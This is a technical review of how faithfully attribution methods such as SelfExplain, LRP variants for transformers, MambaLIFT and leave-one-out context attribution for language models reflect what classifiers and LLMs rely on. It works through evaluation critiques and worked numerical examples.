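SelfExplain's lead over attention is small. The paper reports all the figures as accuracy, but those for the full text and the other methods match the macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) that Jain and colleagues published as means over random seeds. The two measures should be close on SST-2, where the classes are about the same size. Jain and colleagues' attention score ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 across seeds, so SelfExplain's 0.84 is just above that range.

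A larger problem is that the test measures how much the phrases reveal about the label, not how much the original classifier relied on them. A program that ignored the classifier and picked the most emotional words from a sentiment dictionary would probably do well. Phrases chosen by actual leave-one-out scores could do badly, because two redundant words of praise both score zero even though either one reveals the label.

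The global layer scores 0.93. Its phrases come from the training data and not from the sentence, yet they predict the label better than the full text does. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help disambiguate the sentence, but they could also encode the model's own prediction. For two favorable reviews, the global layer retrieved "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter". This does not sound like praise, but a new classifier can still learn to associate the phrase with the label "positive".

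Ahia and colleagues repeated the test on SST-2 but trained the new classifier to recover SelfExplain's predictions instead of the correct labels. It reached 65.0% with the top phrase and 68.9% with the top two, far below 84%. They allowed only phrases of up to five words, and other settings differed too, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Their own method, which adds a word list to the training, reached 68.0% and 70.0%. On one set of tweets, the classifier reached 88.2% with SelfExplain's top phrase, but always answering "toxic" would come close, because the error rates in the paper imply that about 83% of those tweets are toxic.

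### Deleting the top phrases

The most relevant test uses leave-one-out to check the local layer's scores, which were supposed to make leave-one-out unnecessary. Rajagopal and colleagues took 50 random sentences from the SST-2 development set, deleted the phrases that the local layer ranked highest, and ran the XLNet version again. Its accuracy dropped by about 14%, while the accuracy of people who labeled the shortened sentences dropped by 7%.

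The drop shows that the deleted text mattered to the classifier. It does not show that the ranking found the text that mattered most, because the paper describes no control that deletes random phrases of the same length. If random deletions caused a 10% drop, most of the original drop would come from deleting any text at all. The sample is also small. If 14% means seven sentences out of 50, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 26%.

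The paper's list of changed predictions suggests that the control is needed. In one example, only "unflinch" was left of "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate", and any method that deletes nearly the whole text will change some predictions. Another review called the acting, costumes, music, cinematography and sound "all astounding". Without "the acting", it still praised the other four, but the prediction changed to negative. That change seems to come more from the broken sentence than from the missing evidence. One of the nine listed examples doesn't belong there, because its prediction is negative both before and after the deletion.

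Even random snippets can be informative. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of long film reviews from about 30% of the text. People were right 84% of the time with a random continuous passage and 92% of the time with passages that FRESH selected. Without the random condition, the 92% result would seem much stronger.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) include such a control in *Gated Concept Adapters*. Their text classifier's predictions pass through a small set of learned concept variables. They switch off the variables that most support a prediction, then switch off the same number at random and compare the effects. They note that a larger effect from the targeted variables shows that the classifier relies on them, not that each variable is a clean concept. These variables also feed into the prediction, whereas SelfExplain's phrase scores do not.

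A stronger test of SelfExplain would delete every phrase in turn and compare the resulting drops with the relevance scores. For 50 sentences, this would take at most a thousand or so extra runs, which is little computation. Neither Rajagopal and colleagues nor the later papers that reuse the local layer report such a test.

### What human judges could assess

Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain's phrases for 50 SST-2 sentences with the output of a gradient-based saliency method, which scores single words, and of influence functions, which retrieve training examples. The explanations appeared in random order, without the names of the methods. SelfExplain did best on all three questions. It had a gain of 32% in how adequately the explanation justified the prediction and 29% in how understandable the explanation was, and it got the highest average rating for trust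 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The judges saw the sentence, the explanation, the predicted label and, for at least the first two questions, the correct label. They didn't know what the network computed, so they could only assess whether the phrases looked like good reasons. They may also have preferred SelfExplain partly because they would rather read phrases than scattered words, which is little evidence that it chose the right phrases.

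Even as a measure of plausibility, the result depends on which method SelfExplain is compared with. When three judges per dataset compared it with the method of Ahia and colleagues, they preferred SelfExplain for 10% of the SST-2 sentences and the newer method for 28%. They found both satisfactory for 36% and neither for 26%. On one of the two sets of tweets, the judges found neither satisfactory in 46% of cases.

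Rajagopal and colleagues ran one human study with a different design, called forward simulation. Three judges predicted the model's output for 16 sentences, with and without the explanation. The model was wrong on half of these sentences, so someone who always answered with the true sentiment would be right half the time. The explanations improved the judges' predictions by 22% on average. This design is closer to a test of faithfulness, because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

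With three judges and 16 sentences, each condition has only 48 answers. The explanation can also reveal the prediction, because SelfExplain scores phrases for the predicted label. A judge who sees mostly negative phrases can guess "negative" without learning which phrases caused the prediction. Sun and colleagues found that an explanation can help people predict a model's output without being a good explanation. ProtoTEx's explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting a model's output on beer reviews from 81% to 95%, although participants gave its concepts the lowest ratings on most tasks.

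### Phrases that look wrong

Some of the published examples are plausible. The top phrase is "very bad" for the input "very bad." and "an utterly charming french comedy" for a review containing those words. Others are odd. The model classified "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heart warming, nonetheless." as positive, and its top phrases were "corny, schmaltzy" and "of heart". If the scores are read as the effect of removing a phrase, the model would rate this review as less positive without "corny, schmaltzy".

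The classifier may have learned that reviews that open with complaints and continue with "but" tend to end in praise. If so, "corny, schmaltzy" does support "positive", and the explanation is correct even though it surprises people. However, the phrase's vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the score for "corny, schmaltzy" may reflect "heart warming". In that case the score is correct for the vector but misleading if read as a score for the words themselves.

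A less charitable explanation is that W_v has learned the sign opposite to removal, which would give the highest scores to phrases that point away from the predicted label. Two examples from Ahia and colleagues fit this pattern. SelfExplain's explanation for a positive prediction was the film title "big bad love" instead of "a solid performance", and its explanation for a negative one was "the classic disney adaptation", in a sentence that began "A lackluster, unessential sequel". But Ahia and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a problem, and they trained their own copy of the model. Anyone with the trained weights could investigate by comparing W_v with −W_y, or by deleting "corny, schmaltzy" and running the classifier again.

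Another example tests whether the explanations stay stable under small edits. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". When Rajagopal and colleagues removed "very" and added "of people" at the end, the top phrase became "of people", followed by "charming and often affecting". Deleting "of people" would leave the sentence just as favorable, so the phrase's leave-one-out score should be close to zero.

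According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many researchers assume that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. By that standard, the example is evidence against the local layer's faithfulness. But it is a single case, and the second phrase still covers both of the earlier ones. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to apply to language because a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Rajagopal and colleagues present the example as evidence that the global layer is stable, since it retrieved the same training phrases both times.

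### Keyphrases as an indirect test

Joshi and colleagues tested INSPECT, their keyphrase extractor built on the local layer, on scientific texts and news articles. They compared its keyphrases with ones that people had marked. They trained one version of INSPECT on documents from the same dataset it was tested on, and the other on a larger outside collection. The table shows F1, averaged over exact and partial matches, for INSPECT and the best competing method.

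| Dataset | INSPECT, same dataset | Best competitor | INSPECT, outside collection | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC (abstracts) | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.574 | 0.480 |
| SciREX (full papers) | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.375 | 0.379 |
| SemEval-2017 (scientific texts) | 0.389 | 0.367 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| 500N-KPCrowd (news) | 0.276 | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.299 |

INSPECT led on three of the four datasets in the first setting. The paper also claims a lead on three in the second setting, but its averages show a clear lead on only two. All results come from a single training run.

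Joshi and colleagues conclude that topic classifiers rely on keyphrases. The comparison cannot show this, because the people who marked the phrases were judging what matters in the document, not what the classifier used. It is also unclear how much the relevance scores contributed. INSPECT considers only noun phrases, and keyphrases are usually noun phrases. They are also frequent, since a SciERC abstract has about 130 words and 16 marked phrases. A method that returned every noun phrase might therefore do fairly well, but the paper doesn't report its score.

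## Whether propagated scores agree with leave-one-out in transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely LRP scores agree with leave-one-out scores in BERT, a comparison that is missing for SelfExplain. On short film-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.22 with one recent set of propagation rules and 0.52 with another. Both sets adapt LRP to three operations that plain ReLU networks don't contain: products of activations, a softmax inside the network, and layer normalization.

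### Products, softmax and normalization

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores from each query into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output for that query's token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer therefore multiplies activations by other activations twice, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights.

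Take the product z = xy, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 6.

| Method | Score of x | Score of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 · 2 = 6 | 2 · 3 = 6 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 12 |
| Even Shapley split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Treating y as a constant | 6 | 0 | 6 |

As before, the first two methods count the joint effect twice, and so does the version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues tested on products. The scores from the last two methods add up to exactly the change, so they can't match the leave-one-out scores, which add up to 12. A rule that conserves relevance has to disagree with leave-one-out on at least one factor.

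The softmax adds two difficulties. If all the attention scores are zero, every token still gets an equal, positive weight, so part of the output doesn't come from any of the scores. And because the weights must add up to 1, hiding one token increases the weights of all the others.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on every feature. If we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, multiplying all the features by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of the input is zero. The gradient×input scores for a normalized output add up to this derivative, so they also sum to zero.

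Layer normalization turns any two features into (1, −1) if the first is larger. All derivatives are therefore zero, and gradient×input gives both features a score of 0. The features (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If we hold the standard deviation at 1, the first output is (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. Leave-one-out gives 2 and 0, because setting x₁ to zero reverses the output's sign and setting x₂ to zero changes nothing.

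### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare the two main ways of repairing LRP in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants. The attention layer then becomes a sum of the values with fixed weights, so the values receive all the relevance.

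AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also holds the standard deviations fixed, but it splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. Half goes to the values and half to the attention weights. For attention scores zᵢ and weights aᵢ, the softmax rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

This is equivalent to applying gradient×input to the softmax and doesn't conserve relevance. The attention scores' relevance is then split equally between queries and keys.

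To compare these choices with removal, suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The two attended tokens have scalar values of 3 and 1, so the output is 2.76.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.64 | 0.12 |
| AttnLRP (values and keys) | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| Setting the value to zero with the weights fixed | 2.64 | 0.12 |
| Hiding the token and rescaling the weights | 1.76 | −0.24 |

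Within this layer, CP-LRP gives the same scores as leave-one-out with frozen attention weights. But if we hide token 2, all the attention moves to token 1 and the output rises to 3, so token 2's real leave-one-out score is negative. Neither LRP variant shows this. AttnLRP also assigns 0.10 to the query and loses 1.17 of the relevance in the softmax.

Like CP-LRP, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) holds the attention weights fixed, in its case for an image transformer, and describes the result as an explanation of the network given the attention pattern it actually used. Using the full gradient through the attention block instead lowered the paper's localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. Fixing the weights thus produces heatmaps that fit the objects better, but it can't show why the network attended to one token rather than another. The weights alone can't explain this either, because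 different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

Both variants are easy to implement with the automatic differentiation that deep learning software already provides. Arras and colleagues replace a product ab with

½ab + [½ab]

and tell the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The product's value stays the same, but its gradient halves, so gradient×input now gives each factor half of the relevance. For CP-LRP, the software treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants instead. For AttnLRP, this was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT as an existing program that overrides the backward pass layer by layer, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a different approach, with one LRP rule for each basic tensor operation, and covers all but one of the 31,465 operations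 in 15 models, including a Llama and a Mamba model. Running on almost any architecture is useful, but it says little about whether the scores agree with removal.

### Two networks, one function, different scores

Leave-one-out depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. This property is called implementation invariance, and Integrated Gradients has it too. Earlier researchers had shown that LRP lacks it in networks with ReLU and batch normalization layers, and You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's product rule also lacks it.

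Their example is x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). In the first case, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. In the second case, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

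You and colleagues then built two small attention networks without a softmax, so the order of the two matrix multiplications did not affect the output. The networks shared their weights and classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

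In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't simply regroup them. The experiment shows that the scores can depend on arbitrary details of the code, but not how often this happens in practice. Someone who wants to explain the computation rather than the function might accept different scores for different computations. But that doesn't help if the goal is to approximate leave-one-out, which gives both networks the same scores.

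### MambaLIFT: reference differences in a vision model

For a product of three factors, an obvious remedy is to divide the joint effect among all three at once. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, use such a rule to extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier. VMamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer: it reads image patches in sequence and carries information forward in a running state. At each step it multiplies three quantities that all depend on the input:

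new state = (decay) · (old state) + τ · B · u

Here u is the incoming feature, and τ and B control how much of it enters the state.

MambaLIFT expands the change in a product into separate terms and splits each term equally among the factors that change in it. With a reference of zero, each factor in the example 2 · 3 · 4 gets 8, which is also the average over the three possible groupings. For two factors, the rule is the even split that DeepLIFT used for products in 2016. MambaLIFT treats layer normalization as a product of the centred features and a shared scale, and passes relevance back through both instead of holding the standard deviation fixed.

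Kakati and Puhan tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels with the average colour, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They then measured the gap between the two curves of the class logit, where a larger gap is better.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, same references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
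| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLRP is a version of LRP that treats τ, B and the normalization statistics as constants. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant but nearly disappeared when Kakati and Puhan blurred the pixels instead. Much of both methods' performance came from the rule for convolutional layers, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. On separate images used to choose the settings, turning off this extra weight lowered MambaLIFT's score from 4.10 to 2.79 and MambaLRP's from its best of 3.85 to 1.89.

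The scores add up to the logit's difference-from-reference with a typical relative error of about one part in ten million. They depend heavily on the reference. Heatmaps with a black reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with those that used the average colour. The method is also slow. Explaining one image with four references took 8.7 seconds, or 3.2 seconds in a batch, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. Higher numerical precision accounts for part of the extra time.

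The test most relevant to leave-one-out resets one internal mechanism to its reference value and measures the drop in the logit. The rank correlation between these drops and MambaLIFT's relevances was 0.29 for the content entering the state and −0.11 for the memory carried between steps. On average, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the logit difference to memory, but resetting memory throughout the network raised the logit by 29% of that difference. For very small changes, the relevances and the effects of resetting agreed to within 0.14%. The mismatch therefore comes from the size of the intervention, since a large change alters how the mechanisms interact.

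### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. tested LRP on two BERT-base models that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, one on single sentences from SST and the other on full-length reviews from IMDB. They calculated leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time from attention and measuring the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these scores with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations across texts.

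On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.08 for attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. On IMDB, the two LRP variants had correlations of 0.26 and 0.25, and the other two methods were close to zero. Even the highest correlation, 0.52, leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in the leave-one-out scores unexplained.

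You et al. looked for the layers responsible by starting from AttnLRP and switching individual layers to CP-LRP's treatment, which does not propagate relevance through the softmax.

| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| All 12 (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

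On SST, the gain came mostly from the second half of the network. Layer 10 was the single layer that made the largest difference, and using AttnLRP in the first six layers gave slightly better agreement than bypassing the softmax everywhere. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule reduces agreement most in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. Bypassing the softmax in the last two layers made agreement worse on IMDB, and the best result, 0.30, came from bypassing it in roughly the first seven to nine layers.

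They suggest two causes. When the attention scores are all near zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, and LRP spreads relevance over tokens that may not matter. When the scores are large but similar, the slope at the current point poorly approximates the effect of removing a token completely. The experiment doesn't separate these causes from each other, or from the equal split of products, because bypassing the softmax also sends all the relevance to the values.

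Another reason the IMDB results are hard to interpret is that long reviews repeat their evidence, so removing one token often has almost no effect. A low correlation may then reflect noise in the leave-one-out scores as much as errors in LRP.

### Whether leave-one-out should be the yardstick

You et al. call leave-one-out a reference for each feature's true contribution. That is hard to defend for redundant words, and in one of their own tests leave-one-out does worse than the methods they use it to evaluate.

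Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common measures, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let s be the probability of the predicted class and R the set of words that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough.

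Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and the review contains two equally strong words of praise. Either word alone is enough for 0.90, so selecting one gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of 0. Removing a different word lowers the probability to 0.70, but that word alone gives only 0.50. Its comprehensiveness is better, at 0.20, and its sufficiency is worse, at 0.40. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in itself and that a user has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

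A third measure in their paper, infidelity, shows the circularity clearly. It is the average squared error when the attribution scores predict the effect of a set of changes to the input, so the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. As in the comparison by Ancona and colleagues, leave-one-out has zero error by construction when each change sets one feature to zero, and methods with summation-to-delta and a zero reference have zero error when the only change sets all features to zero. For the product xy at (2, 3), the even split of 3 and 3 exactly predicts the effect of removing both features but is off by 3 for each single removal.

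Deletion curves extend comprehensiveness to a whole ranking. They track the output as features are removed one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. Insertion curves start from an empty input and add the features back. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, note that methods that cover up parts of an image generally score well on these curves, as one would expect, because the tests resemble removal. They also train a second network to produce the ranking with the best insertion curve. Its high score on that curve mainly shows that the training worked, although they report that it also did well on other measures.

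The insertion curve also adds no information if it uses the same replacement as the deletion curve, because one is then the other in reverse. In practice, researchers often use black pixels for deletion and blurred ones for insertion. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods on these tests depends strongly on the replacement. MambaLIFT's shrinking lead is another example of this.

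For leave-one-out itself, however, the advantage is guaranteed only at the first step. If the test uses the same replacement and output, no other single feature can cause a larger drop than the one with the highest leave-one-out score. After that, the remaining features may be redundant or may interact, and the scores no longer describe the text that is left. You and colleagues measured the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first:

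| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On IMDB, both LRP variants did about twice as well as leave-one-out. The test removed blocks of 16 tokens, but leave-one-out had scored tokens one at a time, which is when redundancy between tokens would cause problems for it. On SST, AttnLRP had the largest gap even though its correlation with leave-one-out was less than half of CP-LRP's. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) likewise found that LRP did best among the methods it compared in a test that masks the highest-ranked inputs. Removal tests don't always favor leave-one-out, though they may favor removal-based methods in general.

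*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, not to a single true contribution. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and the model must have seen such inputs in training. On this view, gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe only small changes, and removal methods usually fail the second. Leave-one-out is then the right measure of the effect of removing one feature, provided that the model can handle the missing feature, but a poor measure of how several features share the credit.

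### Controlling how much of the text remains

Tests that keep or remove tokens at random have a different bias. "Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each token's score as a probability. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 stays in the text 80% of the time, and the test measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text and looks better.

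*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and got 0.087. Higher is better in this version of the metric.

Their correction raises all the scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If π is 0.6, then α is ½, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3. The tokens keep the same ranking, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

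Huang and Chan applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with five datasets. Random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models. Most of the attribution methods, including DeepLIFT, were within 0.02 of each other, and they generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. On comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for both models. For one model, that lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM's average would fall from 0.92 to 0.55, just below the 0.57 of Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero.

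Huang and Chan also describe a version of the test that freezes the attention weights at their original values. This would suit CP-LRP, which also treats those weights as constant, but they didn't test any form of LRP.

Their perturbations still replace embeddings with zeros. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids gaps with a score close to input marginalization, but uses the language model's own probabilities instead of BERT's. Predictable words will therefore again score near zero.

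### Comparisons across language models

Another way to avoid removal tests is to use a task where grammar determines which word should matter. Arras and colleagues had models choose between a singular and a plural verb in 29,000 natural sentences, then attributed the difference between the two logits to the input tokens. The table shows how often, among correct predictions, at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

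| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Random | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights fixed, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama, and the same was true for larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. On BERT-base, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on the grammar test, although CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on film reviews. These are different tasks, and the grammar test assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so by using the subject. Still, a user who saw only one of these results could choose a different method from a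 user who saw only the other.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared ten methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets of factual statements, questions about a passage and film reviews. They scored each method by combining two tests, one that replaced the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors and one that kept only those tokens. Their own method, LTP, came first on all three datasets.

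| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Input×gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP's lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models, from GPT-2 Large to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. But the comparison includes neither leave-one-out nor LRP, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP, the method most similar to it. The two use similar rules for the softmax, and LTP's default settings send half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, the same proportions as AttnLRP.

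Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP's scores for the model's 1,024 attention heads with activation patching, which overwrites one head's output at a time and reruns the model. On 200 examples of a task about identifying a person in a sentence, the correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. They attribute the gap to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. Among the heads that mattered, the rank correlation was 0.905. On the passage questions, LTP took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371 seconds. Because propagation is so much faster, it can be used to find the few components worth testing, and patching can then measure their effects directly.

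## Leave-one-out for language models with long inputs

Propagation methods are fast, but their scores can differ considerably from the effects of removing words. The difference in speed matters most when a language model reads a long text, such as a contract or a set of search results, before it answers. If the text has 200 passages, a user may want to know which ones the answer depends on.

### From a label to a generated answer

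A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so its outputs with and without a phrase are easy to compare. A language model may word its whole answer differently once a passage is missing. The usual solution is to keep the original response and measure how probable the model finds it in each case. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a passage s as

score(s) = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s)

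where R is the response, Q is the question and C is the context, meaning all the passages together. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If removing a passage lowers this sum by 5 nats, the model is about 148 times less likely to give that exact response.

A single run returns the log-probability of every token. A user can therefore add up the log-probabilities within each sentence and see which passages support which sentence, without any extra runs. But the score depends on the wording as well as the facts. Suppose the response is "It turns blue", and the model would write "The coating turns blue" if one passage were missing. Removing that passage makes the original response less probable, so the passage gets a positive score even though the answer is the same.

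With 200 passages, leave-one-out needs 201 runs, one with the full context and one for each missing passage. Testing every pair as well adds 200 · 199 / 2 = 19,900 runs. Each run processes almost the entire context. Doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the computation for single removals, because there are twice as many runs and each is twice as long.

### AttriBoT: four ways to save computation

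Liu and colleagues reduce this cost with four approximations, which a user can combine.

The first reuses earlier results. In most current language models, the vectors that the attention layers compute for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing passage 150 doesn't change the vectors for the first 149 passages, so the program can store them and process only the rest.

The second shortcut uses the structure of the text to score sentences. The program first removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the highest scores and discards the rest. It then removes each sentence in turn from the shortened text. With 200 sentences in 20 paragraphs, of which it keeps two, the model processes about a tenth as much text as it would if the program scored every sentence in the full text. The shortcut assumes that interactions between sentences are small, so that a paragraph's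 score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores.

In the third method, the large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family calculates how probable that response is with and without each passage. The fourth method uses the smaller model's scores only to select candidate passages, which the large model then scores again.

The table shows how well each assumption held for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

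| Approximation | Speed-up | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing earlier results | 2 in theory, 1.6 measured | Identical except for rounding |
| Paragraphs before sentences | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Paragraph scores correlate at 0.97 with the sums of sentence scores |
| Smaller model | In theory, about 9 with 8 billion parameters and 70 with 1 billion | Scores correlate at 0.94 and 0.88 with those of the large model |
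| Smaller model selects, large model rescores | Close to that of the smaller model on long contexts | The 8-billion model's top ten sentences include 85% of those that stand out in the large model |

Together, the approximations made scoring more than 300 times as fast, so it took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response.

To measure the error, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to find the passages with unusually high exact scores, then checked how high those passages came in the approximate rankings. On three datasets with Llama models, AttriBoT was more accurate for a given amount of computation than attention weights, gradients, sentence similarity and ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. With a large Qwen model, attention weights did unexpectedly well and AttriBoT was not always the best.

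The paper also reports a loss of only 10% at a 300-fold speed-up, measured by how well AttriBoT and exact leave-one-out each agree with sentences that people had marked as important. AttriBoT's error against the exact scores was larger. The contexts were short by current standards, averaging 1,200 to 4,100 tokens and 38 to 50 passages.

### Sketching: all the scores from a few random directions

AttriBoT's approximations have no accuracy guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm whose accuracy is guaranteed if the model meets a certain condition. The number of model calls the algorithm needs stops growing once the prompt is long enough.

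The algorithm first makes removal gradual by giving each token i a deletion weight wᵢ between 0 (present) and 1 (deleted). Every attention layer multiplies the attention to that token by 1 − wᵢ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two tokens have attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, half-deleting the first (wᵢ = 0.5) changes them to 0.79 and 0.21. Setting wᵢ = 1 hides token i from the attention of all other tokens in every layer. The method also works for passages if all the tokens in a passage share one weight.

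The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function φ of the weights, so it has a Taylor expansion. For the removal of token i alone, the expansion is

φ(without i) = φ(full prompt) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass gives the first-order terms aᵢ for all tokens, but using only these terms assumes that the function is linear between "present" and "deleted". For n tokens, the second-order coefficients form an n × n table, and the third-order coefficients form an n × n × n array. With 10,000 tokens, that array has a trillion entries, but leave-one-out needs only the 10,000 on its diagonal.

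Random directions make it possible to estimate the diagonal without calculating the rest. Take two tokens with the second-order table

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | b₁₁ | b₁₂ |
| Token 2 | b₁₂ | b₂₂ |

Multiplying the first row by the direction (1, 1) gives b₁₁ + b₁₂, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives b₁₁ − b₁₂. The average is b₁₁, because the interaction between the tokens, b₁₂, cancels. With many tokens, the interactions cancel on average over random directions. The program gets these products by differentiating the backward pass along the chosen direction, so it never has to build the table.

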